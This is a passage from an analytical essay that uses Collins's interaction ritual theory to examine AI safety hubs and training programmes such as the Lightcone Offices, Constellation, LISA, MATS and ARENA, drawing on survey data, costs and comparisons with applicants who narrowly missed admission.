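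People needed an invitation and a keycard to enter the offices, but Pace came to think that this barrier separated the wrong people. Lightcone invited people whose work its team respected, and those in good standing with effective altruist organisations and funders. It kept out people whom others would find repellent or who had broken important norms. Over the last year, Pace had chosen mostly on good standing. In Collins's model, a barrier helps because everyone inside knows who is taking part in the same activity, but the barrier at the offices mostly showed who had a reputation or a grant.

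The office as a whole had no common focus, much like the hypothetical floor of desks that scores zero on this ingredient. A hundred people worked on their own projects, and the hosts had promised not to interfere.

Mood is the hardest ingredient to judge from the messages. Pace described a lack of spirit, and Habryka described dread about AI and stress about status. A gloomy ritual can still succeed, as when mourners leave a funeral more attached to one another, but only if people gather to share the feeling. Pace invited users to talk over the closure at a Friday lunch and announced a goodbye party for the last day. Neither founder mentioned an earlier gathering of that kind, such as one after the FTX fraud.

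The office did have symbols, but they came from years of online writing and earlier meetings, and sharing the space in Berkeley seems to have added few new ones. Pace recalled a newcomer who was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, the newcomer admitted to knowing little about him and to repeating a phrase that a colleague often used. Such names can mark membership for people who have never read the work behind them.

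### Three exceptions

Pace named three cases in which people did invest in one another: Alex Mennen's mathematics talks; John Wentworth's Framing Practica, in which people practiced applying a general concept to new examples; and the shard theory teams, who worked together hoping to do something incredible. Each gave a small group one thing to focus on. This fits the prediction that focused meetings matter more than floor space, and it is the best support for Collins's theory in the history of the offices.

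The support is limited because Pace did not record how often these groups met, who came or what they felt afterwards. Energetic people may be more likely to organise talks, in which case their energy came before the meetings. The shard theorists also had their own research programme, and Mullins thought a research programme mattered more to a cluster than its building.

Search costs explain less than they might seem to. A shared building is supposed to introduce strangers, but Pace saw few new projects except between people who already had a long history. The experiments would lead us to expect few, however. At the Harvard rates, sharing a room would add only about six partnerships among 100 residents, and a host who was often at another site could easily overlook six in a year and a half. The Paris laboratories were neighbours for at least two years before they published together more often,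 and the offices lasted less than 20 months.

Pace had reason to be cautious about a host's view of the office. Before it closed, Pace interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects that had gone unnoticed. Pace did not list them, but the interviews left Pace more hopeful about building something similar. A regular at one of the smaller gatherings might also have reported plenty of in-jokes that a host had missed.

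Habryka's experience fits the theory poorly. Collins predicts that people at the centre of a group gain the most energy, but Habryka, who was among the most central people as head of the organisation that ran the building, reported stress and a loss of direction. A defender could answer that running an office is different from being the focus of attention at its seminars. That distinction is fair, but we would need to check it against what Habryka did at the offices from day to day.

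### Events in place of desks at Lighthaven

When a reader later asked why Lightcone had closed one shared space and then made another its priority, Habryka described several differences between them. Lighthaven mostly hosts programmes and events. Only about 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, are permanent residents, a number Habryka expected to grow very slowly. Lighthaven also charges for most things, which Habryka thought made relationships there much less strange and sycophantic. It chooses its programmes more carefully and draws in more people from neighbouring communities. In another reply, the team said Lightcone had never stopped believing in meeting in person, but regretted which people it had invested in.

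The new arrangement is close to Durkheim's rhythm of long stretches apart and short, intense assemblies. Pace had wanted something like this in 2023, an "ongoing festival" of workshops and retreats with perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers. An event's programme gives everyone what Collins calls a mutual focus of attention, and the residents are few enough to meet every day. His theory would predict strong ties among the residents, and a burst of enthusiasm among the visitors that fades unless they keep meeting somewhere else.

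One organiser's account shows how such enthusiasm can lead to another event. Manifold, a company that runs a prediction market, held its first conference at Lighthaven. The organiser, writing for Lightcone, recalled feeling "wholesome and excited" in a way they had not felt at other conferences for a long time, and said this feeling led Lightcone to hold its own conference the following year. This fits Collins's claim that people with emotional energy organise the next meeting. But the organiser was writing to attract people to the new event, and nobody has published accounts from visitors who went home unmoved.

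Lighthaven charges for its use but does not support itself. When the renovation was finished, Lightcone's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* quoted about $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects that Lightcone thought good for the world. In December 2025 Lightcone reported that Lighthaven had cost about $3.6 million that year, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and had earned about $3.2 million. Donors made up the rest. Habryka warned that if Lightcone raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, it would probably shut down and begin selling the campus. By June 2026 Lightcone's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155, not counting gifts made by other routes. Lightcone's earlier office closed when its founders could still have kept it going, but Lighthaven needs enough money to survive, however much good feeling its events produce.

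### Three offices that stayed open

Constellation, FAR.Labs and LISA still offer desks to people from many organisations, which Lightcone has stopped doing. The table compares their terms, based on Constellation's *Programs* and *Visiting Fellowship*, FAR.AI's *Programs*, and LISA's founding post and programme page.

| | Constellation | FAR.Labs | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Established people and organisations in its network get ongoing access; others come on fellowships or short visits | Individuals and organisations working on trustworthy and secure AI, by application | Applicants whose mission, research record and "cultural fit" satisfy the organisers |
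| Who pays | Constellation pays for visiting fellows' travel, housing and meals | Visits of up to four weeks are free; longer members pay fees set to cover costs | Some short visits are free; long-term residents pay varying rates |
| Regular meals | Lunch and dinner every weekday | Lunch and dinner every day | Lunch and dinner for residents |
| Regular meetings | Talks | Seminars, workshops and socials | Lunchtime talks, a weekly Breakfast Club and groups that discuss new papers |

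#### Constellation

Constellation is the largest of the three. Over 200 people from dozens of organisations use the building each week, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. Hundreds more make shorter visits each year.

Its managers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Pace's. In a description for job-seekers, Constellation contrasts itself with conferences and summits because its continuous operation gives relationships and trust time to develop. Collins's theory offers some support to both sides. Large gatherings are good at charging symbols with feeling, which everyday shop talk then helps to maintain. The megachurches that Wellman and colleagues studied combined a big Sunday service with small groups during the week. Constellation comes closest to that combination, since its staff also run retreats and workshops.

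Constellation's visiting fellows come to the building three or more days a week on average and cannot take part remotely. No activity is compulsory, so Constellation avoids the forced rituals that leave people drained, but nothing ensures a common focus. It relies on its lunches and dinners as "natural opportunities" to discuss research, and a couple of hundred people cannot hold one conversation over lunch. Interaction ritual theory would predict that loyalties form around particular tables and teams.

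Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Constellation that he had always wanted to belong to a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, and that it was the only place that had ever felt like that. Other testimonials point to different mechanisms. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research praised the density of AI safety talent, which could reduce the effort of finding relevant people. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, doubted that the job there or a permanent move to Berkeley would have come so soon without the visiting fellowship. Constellation chose these quotations for publication, so they show which benefits are possible but not how common they are. The coordinator's advertised duties included understanding members' experience, but Constellation does not seem to have published a survey of its users.

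Constellation's limit on visiting fellowships could help to test Collins's account. A fellow may stay for at most six months in any two-year period, so someone who uses the full allowance must then be away for 18 months unless they can return by another route. Collins guessed that beliefs fall off drastically after one to two years without taking part in rituals. Constellation could ask former fellows at the end of those 18 months which research agenda they favour and whom they still work with. Fellows who went home to a city with its own hub would make a better comparison group than those who moved to Berkeley, since the keenest people are the most likely to move.

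The centre was open in November 2026, when Constellation listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive and Alexandra Bates as interim director of convening. Ross had previously led the convening team. Convening, which means helping people across the field meet and coordinate, is one of Constellation's four stated strategies, along with placing people in jobs, starting organisations and helping organisations grow.

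#### FAR.Labs

FAR AI, which had its main office at Lightcone, opened FAR.Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. About six months later, FAR AI reported that the new office had roughly 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations, and hoped to reach 40 to 50.

That modest size may be an advantage. By November 2026 FAR.Labs had an event space for 50 people, so a membership of the size it first planned could attend one seminar together, which would be much harder at Constellation. But people from the four anchor organisations already have colleagues and meetings there. If they stay close to one another, that may be due more to their employers than to the building.

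FAR.Labs ran at cost or at a slight loss in 2023 and aimed to fund itself entirely from members' fees. A fee makes people's attachment to the office a little easier to observe, because somebody has to decide that membership is worth paying for, whereas free lunches also attract people who don't much care who else is there. A fee is still weak evidence, since an employer may pay for a desk that its staff would give up without regret. FAR.AI was still accepting visitors and longer-term members in November 2026. It has not published a survey of them or a detailed account of how it chooses between applicants.

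#### The London Initiative for Safe AI

LISA has published more than the other two about what it wants its community to be. Its *Membership overview* describes a balance between growing a diverse community and keeping an office with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity". People who work mainly elsewhere can become visiting members, who get a Slack invitation, access to the communal areas and the right to reserve a desk. Organisations can also join, book private offices and run their own programmes in the building.

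LISA's founders expected some of the residents' ideas to fail, and wanted to support many agendas so that they would not all fail together. They promised to guard against groupthink and to look for residents with "humility and curiosity". In a funding request, LISA said that residents had helped to develop six agendas through the MATS extension, including the study of situational awareness (what an AI system knows about its own circumstances) and attempts to formalise natural abstractions (concepts that very different minds might all arrive at). LISA therefore houses the beginnings of several camps, and Collins's theory would predict that residents feel more loyalty to LISA than to any one agenda. By the founders' standards, that would be a success.

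The weekly timetable also seems to build attachment to LISA more than to any one camp. Lunchtime talks on Tuesdays and Thursdays give a whole room one focus, but the speaker and subject keep changing while the place stays the same. A group that meets to discuss papers on one problem would do more to strengthen a camp. Larger events also bring in people from outside. The LISA events calendar in May 2026 included hackathons, a talk on automating research into AI control and an onstage conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, for which more than 120 people had signed up.

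Donors have paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy first gave £640,000 over two years for the coworking space. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a further £1,268,000 in March 2025 and lists a grant of £563,600 for general support. The three grants total almost £2.5 million. In early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff, housed researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities, and was looking for a chief executive to find more donors and other income. In August 2026 LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, named Apollo Research, ARENA and Pivotal among the groups there and announced a cohort at LISA from January to April 2027.

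### What LISA's users report

LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, a set of seven statements, is the nearest thing to a user survey from any of these offices. Six of the statements mention being more productive or having a very productive time. Sohaib Imran, a researcher at Lancaster University, estimated a productivity gain of nearly 50% and attributed it partly to a "helpful illusion of accountability" from having colleagues nearby. An anonymous researcher said that the place felt like home. None of the seven described loyalty to a particular research agenda, though they may not have been asked about it.

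Hoagy Cunningham's statement gives the most detailed account of how an office can change someone's research direction. In early 2023 Cunningham was a first-time independent researcher who worked in the British Library, hardly spoke to anyone and felt lonely. Around April Cunningham joined the London workspace that later became LISA, and got "a big energy boost from having a community". People in the office were discussing a paper on superposition, the idea that a neural network can represent more concepts in its internal activity than it has units. Cunningham began working on the problem with another researcher and emailed a third, who suggested contacting Lee Sharkey.

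Sharkey had already made progress on the same idea but had no time to pursue it. The idea was to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to separate the first network's mixed-up activity into distinct features. Cunningham took it over, Sharkey became Cunningham's mentor at MATS, and they produced a paper on it that summer. Anthropic later offered Cunningham a job. Cunningham thought this would have been very unlikely without the office, and put the chance of getting into MATS without it at perhaps 50%.

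Each explanation could account for part of this story. Collins would look for the energy and the absorbing conversations, which came before the change of direction. The introduction to Sharkey fits the search-cost explanation, and it happened by email. Selection played a part because Cunningham already had a grant and an interest in alignment, and the grant also paid for the time. The story resembles Robert Solow's drift into economics from the office near Paul Samuelson's, and it has the same weakness, because people who joined the workspace and made no progress had little reason to write a testimonial.

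Cunningham's report also seems to contradict Habryka, who had heard that people thought better once they left Berkeley. The two reports may concern people at different stages. Cunningham was new and isolated, while Habryka was describing researchers who had seemed promising for several years and presumably knew everyone already. If a hub helps mainly by making people easier to find, newcomers should gain more than long-standing members, who still face the distractions and social pressure. A survey that asked users how long they had been coming could easily check this.

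### Admission, fees and inner circles

Habryka wrote in October 2022 that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, with the money and status they brought, had made the "inner circle dynamics" of the Bay Area much worse. Although well connected, Habryka worried about being left out of some important gathering, and feared that the offices had solidified a hierarchy that was not based on anything Habryka valued. One of Pace's interviewees often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in a piece of research or were working out how rewards were handed out, because both kinds of newcomer asked the same questions.

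By Collins's account, a hub that succeeds in making its members feel special will make other people feel excluded. Money can also make people feel excluded, without any ritual. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff were working at Constellation when the funder made its 2023 grant, and people have a reason to eat lunch with a funder even if the conversation is dull. The distinction between ritual and money matters when measuring cohesion, because people who sit near a funder may seem devoted to the group only until the grants are decided.

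The organisers have responded to the problem in different ways, and Lightcone chose to charge. Paying guests owe the host less, and the host has to make fewer judgements about who deserves a place, although Lightcone still makes some when it gives discounts to projects it favours. But fees can also keep people out. One anonymous MATS scholar, otherwise full of praise for LISA, complained that its high fees deterred many people and kept the community smaller than it could be. LISA's founders had asked people who could not pay to get in touch anyway.

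LISA responded to worries about who belongs by publishing criteria. After a reader hoped that a planned 70/30 balance of technical and non-technical members would not become a rigid limit, LISA replied that there was "certainly no rigid split" and that it would judge each application against its membership document. But criteria such as cultural fit leave a lot to the judges. The founders planned for the judges to rely on an advisory board of people from the member organisations, so existing members would help decide who joins. LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion. Coworking companies often reserve that right, but a person who loses a desk at LISA also loses their profession's main meeting place in London.

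Constellation first offers most newcomers a limited stay. In 2025 it said its visiting fellowship was aimed at people who "haven't spent much time in our office before". This brings in new people, but ongoing access still goes to established people already in its network. Someone turned down in one city may also find some of the same people involved in a hub in another. In 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the official list for LISA's charity, included Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Ryan Kidd, who helped to found LISA. None of the hubs has published how many people apply, how many it refuses or what happens to those it refuses. Refused applicants would be the most useful comparison group for studying the effects of having a desk at a hub.

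## Retreats, workshops and cohort fellowships

Unlike the shared offices, training programmes publish how many people they turn away. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list, according to its analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026). ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished it. Both programmes also survey the people they admit, so there are far more figures on fellowships than on offices. The organisers who collect these figures also have to raise money, and almost none of the figures concern applicants who didn't get in.

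### From four-day workshops to ten-week cohorts

Short residential workshops came first. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught techniques for clearer thinking, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, jointly ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Technically trained newcomers ate, slept and argued about AI together for a few days, and MIRI could look for recruits among them. Living together like this easily supplies Collins's four ingredients for an interaction ritual.

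Some newer workshops work differently. Lim's *My First AI Safety Workshop* describes one that FAR.AI held in London. Applicants had to say whom they hoped to meet, and roughly 15% of those from Lim's own fellowship got an invitation. An app listed everyone attending so that guests could book private conversations in advance, and Lim had three or four a day. This is an efficient way to help people find each other, but a day of private appointments gives the group as a whole little to focus on.

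Ryan Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and now helps run the programme, told the podcast Into AI Safety that all five pilot participants came from the AI safety course that BlueDot Impact now teaches. By the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, and now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort. The ratio has fallen from about three participants per mentor to little more than one. Unless several mentors supervise a group together, a fellow's closest working circle is now the fellow and one mentor. In that case, Collins's theory would lead us to expect loyalty to one senior researcher, or to the cohort as a whole, more than to a small group of peers.

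### One encounter after another

A MATS fellow's chain of encounters begins before arrival. For summer 2026, a language model screened the applications and graded those that passed. About 600 people then applied to specific research streams, and mentors ranked their own applicants. Fellows are therefore chosen by a mentor with a research agenda before they arrive. If they are still working on that agenda years later, the mentor's choice may explain it as well as the fellowship does.

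Everyone in a MATS cohort starts and finishes together. The autumn 2026 cohort was due to run from 28 September to 4 December, with MATS covering housing, meals and travel and paying a stipend of $5,000 a month. Alumni describe learning to see the field as their mentors see it. One called this "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" and thought it the most valuable part of the programme. Another gained the same understanding from seminars, peers and people at parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular. The summer 2025 cohort ended with a symposium, where ten fellows gave talks and all the fellows presented their projects in a poster session. In Collins's terms the symposium was a formal ritual, with one audience, one speaker at a time and a date everyone had worked towards.

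ARENA is shorter and more intensive. Participants hear a lecture in the morning and then write code in pairs. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form about how the pairing went, and a program uses the answers to match people who work well together. In effect, the system finds encounters that go well, though nobody designed it with Collins's theory in mind. Most of the latest cohort liked working in pairs, but ARENA found that opinions differed more about this than about anything else in the course. At least twice a week an outside researcher comes to speak. Some speakers are former participants, such as Liza Tennant, who took the fifth course and spoke to the seventh and eighth.

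Participants in the same cohort repeatedly said they learnt most about the wider field over lunch and dinner at LISA, and one said that eating with different people made it easier to ask for help. These accounts are more about easier access to information and help than about solidarity.

The chain of interaction rituals is weakest after a programme ends. MATS lets some scholars continue for four months, and in 2024 it accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. In its report on that extension, MATS says some scholars felt more isolated or missed the "collaborative energy" of the main programme. Many alumni stay in the programme's Slack for job leads and discussion. Some also asked for occasional talks and organised discussion groups, but MATS doubted that these would be worthwhile. Interaction ritual theory implies that such meetings would be more valuable than MATS judged.

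### What alumni say they gained

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 people answered the MATS alumni survey, about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS counted around then. MATS analysed 106 of the replies. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from staff. MATS writes in its summary that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often, but its table contradicts this. None of the listed answers concerns motivation or belonging, which Collins would look for, so the survey could hardly have detected them. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound.

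An earlier MATS survey, in 2024, drew replies from 72 alumni of the first four cohorts, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 82% said that their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. But only 30% said they would have come without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023.

One respondent wrote that without the community "I likely wouldn't be as committed to building a career in AIS [AI safety]". This is the closest the surveys come to describing lasting emotional energy. Another called the experience slightly negative because it made them feel they had no place in the community, and said it had slowed their involvement. Collins expects both reactions, depending on how central a person was to the gathering.

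In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, including 29% who worked independently. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 were known to be in the field. The true share was between 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90%, if they had all stayed. Ryan Kidd later put the share of pre-2025 alumni working on AI safety at 80%, which suggests that the true figure is nearer the top of that range.

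These figures measure loyalty to the field rather than to a particular alignment camp, so a former fellow who moves from one agenda to a rival one still counts as a success. The surveys provide even less evidence on whether cohort members stay together. In 2024, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 15% had made none of the listed kinds of connection, but MATS did not report how many were still working with somebody from their cohort. One scholar had been continuously discussing research with a mentor for almost two years, but this is a single case and involves a mentor rather than a cohort member.

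### Two ARENA cohorts in one year

ARENA changed its housing between two courses in 2026 and surveyed each cohort on the last day of its course. In January and February it housed the whole cohort in one block near LISA, and participants praised the chance to get to know one another outside working hours. For the next course the flats were 40 minutes away, and several participants thought a closer building would have helped the group to bond.

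| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Enjoyment, out of 10 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Value of being based at LISA, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Named skills as the most valuable gain | 14 | 18 |
| Named connections | 12 | 12 |
| Named confidence | 12 | 5 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field, before and after | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |

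The first cohort enjoyed itself more, and more than twice as many of its members named confidence, which is part of what Collins means by emotional energy. Both results fit the idea that living together adds something. But members of the second cohort were slightly more likely to name connections, and their confidence that they belonged in the field rose three times as much. Both groups ended at 8.7 on that measure, so the first cohort, which started higher, may have had less room to rise.

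The courses also differed in other ways. The second took place during heatwaves, in flats without air conditioning and an office that several participants found crowded. It had more doctoral students, many of them from outside AI safety, who rated their own skills lower at the start. Two cohorts are too few to separate these causes, but they do show that the happier cohort is not always the one whose commitment grows more, which is a reason to be careful with enjoyment scores. In ARENA's fourth course, with 33 participants, the most common answer about what people had gained was meeting talented and like-minded peers, so the balance between company and skill varies between cohorts.

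### In person and online

Online programmes can reach people who cannot move to Berkeley or London. BlueDot teaches AI safety through online courses with small discussion groups. AI Safety Camp forms project teams around a research mentor, and SPAR pairs part-time mentees with remote mentors. The outcome measure these programmes most often have in common with MATS is the number of people who go on to work in the field.

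| Programme | Whom the organisers or evaluators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | The 46% of alumni who replied | 78% in alignment work |
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | All 342 participants, mostly from public profiles | 36% in AI safety about two years later, up from 5% at the start |
| AI Safety Camp | Participants, from a survey and tracking | 5–10% plausibly became AI safety researchers |

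These figures don't allow a fair comparison of online and in-person training. BlueDot looked up everybody, whereas MATS relied on replies, and counting the MATS alumni who didn't reply as outside the field would lower its figure to the same 36%. The AI Safety Camp estimate uses a narrower outcome, and the camp met in person in its early years. MATS also takes people who are much further along. BlueDot's breakdown is more useful than its total. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 already had tentative plans to do so when they applied. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot's staff believe most of them would not be in the field without the course. If the staff are right, an online course can lead a few people into AI safety without their meeting in person.

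The programmes also share people, so some successes appear in more than one programme's record. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles to trace more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. The true numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes. Someone who learns the subject online, tries a remote project and then spends a summer in Berkeley has followed the kind of chain that Collins describes, except that the first steps took place online.

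The 2024 MATS extension offers the best chance of a fair test. Its 36 scholars all went through the same selection and had the same staff. About 45% worked at LISA, 11% at FAR.Labs and 45% remotely. MATS did not break down the results by location. It reported that 75% of the scholars published something, but its follow-up five months later reached only 18 people. The 16 who answered the earlier survey were mostly from LISA.

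Scholars who stayed away mainly cited visa problems and personal reasons. Those kept out of London by visa rules are a good comparison group for those who got in, because the rules have little to do with enthusiasm. Absences for personal reasons are harder to interpret. Some remote scholars already lived in the United States and still preferred not to work in Berkeley. Habryka had heard something similar from researchers who thought better at a distance. Among scholars who did sign up for LISA, 58% used it regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never. Past scholars advised new ones to seek people out at the hub even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

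MATS could now repeat the comparison on a larger scale, since it offered some places in its summer 2026 cohort remotely. Participants in ARENA's latest five-week course guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same things alone, and one said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course. ARENA could check them with a similar comparison for skills, by surveying people who worked through its free online teaching material by themselves.

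### What a place costs

Kidd says that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. A remote programme would also have to pay much of this. For a ten-week cohort, the stipend that MATS advertised for autumn 2026 comes to about $11,500, and the computing budget to as much as $18,400. Part of the remainder is spent on bringing fellows together, mostly on housing, meals and office space.

ARENA's cost per participant is harder to work out. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 but does not say what the money covered. If it paid only for the fourth course, it came to about £7,500 for each of the 33 participants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records £817,200, which would be about £9,700 each if it paid for three courses of 28 people, though that is only a guess. ARENA is cheaper than MATS partly because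 its course lasts five weeks rather than ten.

### What the near-misses did

We can't weigh any of these costs against a benefit without knowing what the fellows would have done otherwise. Suppose a programme admits 100 of 2,000 applicants, and 80 of those admitted are still in the field two years later. To find out how much the programme contributed to that 80% retention rate, we need to compare the fellows with similar people who didn't attend. The closest are the 100 applicants ranked just below them. The table uses Kidd's cost per fellow, which comes to $4.08 million for the cohort.

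| Near-misses in the field after two years | Extra people in the field because of the programme | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | about $58,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $408,000 |
| 80% | 0 | no amount would be enough |

The 80% is the same in every row, but the cost of each extra person differs sevenfold between the first and third. The calculation ignores improvements in people's work, which may be the larger benefit. It also assumes that the near-misses are as promising as the people admitted. If they are slightly weaker, the table makes the programme look better than it is.

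Many near-misses probably stay in AI safety. ARENA's first admission criterion is how likely a person is to pursue AI safety, which is also the outcome it later reports. Eight of its latest 26 participants already worked in the field or had come from another fellowship. Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up by the end, all from offers they had received before the course began. MATS reports that its mentors in winter 2023–24 gave the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before. A person rejected by one programme may also get into another, in which case the comparison measures the value of MATS over the next-best fellowship rather than over no fellowship.

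Nobody appears to have published a study that follows rejected applicants. An ARENA organiser has said that staff looked into what happened to their rejected applicants and found that attending made a difference to people on the margin of admission. The analysis is unpublished, and the organiser accepted that the prestige of having attended could explain the effect.

Two comparison groups already exist. One is the MATS waiting list. If 80% of the 120 people with offers and 65% of the 63 on the list were in the field two years later, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. The other is the 17 people ARENA selected for its seventh and eighth courses who could not come (nine of 34 and eight of 35). This group is smaller but better matched, because its members passed the same selection as the participants. Some may have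 stayed away because they had found a job, so a researcher would have to ask each of them why they did not come.

### Four days or ten weeks

In messages Lightcone published about closing its offices, Ben Pace argued that MATS invested in people before knowing them. Many fellows came to the offices for two and a half months. Pace would have preferred to invite people to something like a four-day AIRCS workshop, get to know them by thinking alongside them, then invest further in a smaller number of the best.

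MATS's own analysis gives this view some support. The information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A timed coding test predicted who got in but had no relation to those ratings. If applications and tests predict so little, selectors might learn more from four days of conversation. However, these figures cover only people whom MATS admitted, and any measure predicts poorly within a group that has already passed a strict filter. The ratings are also rough, since mentors tended to score a fellow as good or bad at everything.

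Cost is another argument for the workshop. At $250 per person per day, the top rate Lightcone has quoted for Lighthaven, four days for 200 people would cost $200,000 before travel, about as much as five fellowships. MATS would recover that if the workshop prevented five bad choices in a cohort of 120.

The case for a longer stay is that research takes time to judge. Scholars in the 2024 extension generally felt they were only starting to build momentum by the end of the ten-week main programme, and many said the extension was the only stage when they produced work others could assess. The ten weeks also act as a trial, after which MATS uses the mentor's endorsement and a research plan to choose whom to keep on. In four days, hosts would learn less about a person's research, though they might learn a good deal about how that person argues.

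Collins's theory suggests a further problem with choosing people at a workshop. The hosts would take part in the ritual they were using to judge the guests, and would feel warmest towards those who had made the four days go well. That is a different quality from being able to work alone on a hard problem for a year. Habryka's regret about keeping awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices suggests this is a real risk.

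MATS could test Pace's proposal by inviting its strongest 200 applicants to a four-day workshop and asking the hosts to predict how a mentor would later rate each person. It would then admit people by its present method, without looking at the predictions, and later check whether they were more accurate than predictions based on the application forms. Around 80 of the attendees would not be admitted, and following them for two years would also give the first direct evidence of how long the effects of a short retreat last.

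## Shared language, loyalty and insularity in AI safety

Collins expects a successful gathering to produce collective symbols and a group morality that protects them. Outsiders can look for both without access to a hub, because a group's words, ceremonies and quarrels over loyalty tend to become public. Several people have documented them in AI safety, though few had Collins's theory in mind.

### Four ways of building a field

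The fullest study from outside is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues in the journal First Monday. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one epistemic community, meaning a group with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

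The research began in 2022, while FTX's charitable fund was giving large sums to the field. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met people with these interests at academic and industry events. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were a tight cluster outside the mainstream, and that FTX's money seemed likely to spread their influence. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the team started from the fund's grants and also looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers website linked to effective altruism. Many of the people they came across had studied the same few subjects, mainly computing, engineering, mathematics and physics, and had read the same books, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

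The team examined four activities, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when it announced a talk by Ahmed:

- Online community-building: web forums bring newcomers into the discussion, and careers sites direct them to jobs.
- Forecasting: people put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AI that outperforms humans.
- Research papers: authors often post them on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them.
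- Prize competitions: sponsors offer money for work on a question they have chosen.

The four reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the forums in the evenings. The student then realises that the community that influenced these choices is also changing how companies, universities and journalists think about AI.

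None of the four activities depends on meeting in person, so the study is a serious challenge to the idea that shared places hold the field together. The method accounts for part of the result, because researchers who start from public records such as grant lists, job boards and forums will mostly find online mechanisms rather than private gatherings such as lunch at Constellation. The imaginary student's path also begins in a student society, which presumably meets in person.

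Some of Ahmed's observations fit Collins's theory fairly well. People wearing clothes with effective altruist branding told Ahmed that they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. If arguments alone recruited people, it would be hard to explain why some who only partly accept the ideas feel solidarity with the group and wear its symbols. Ahmed also thinks many people are looking for somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma, which would be a reason to value the community even if its meetings were never exciting.

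The end of FTX was a small test of the money explanation. Ahmed had asked the team what they would have learned if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed, but by 2024 Ahmed was describing the community as bigger than ever. Its survival is evidence against the idea that one donor's money held it together, but only weak evidence about the role of money in general, because Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) kept funding it.

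The editors of the First Monday issue told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had objected to how negative some of its papers were about their subjects, and that the authors had reviewed one another's work instead. Ahmed's study of a community that checks its own research was therefore reviewed in a similar way. Others can easily verify Ahmed's description of the four activities because the forums and competitions are public. The critical judgements, such as Ahmed's remark that people in the field had created a "self aggrandizing hero narrative", need more caution.

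### Symbols that began in print

Religion News Service calls the rationalist community an "internet-born movement". According to a commenter on *Designing Ritual*, a LessWrong post, the full name of the community's in-person New York group was "Overcoming Bias / Less Wrong NYC Rationality Group", after two blogs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a Harry Potter story, with their decision to enter the field.

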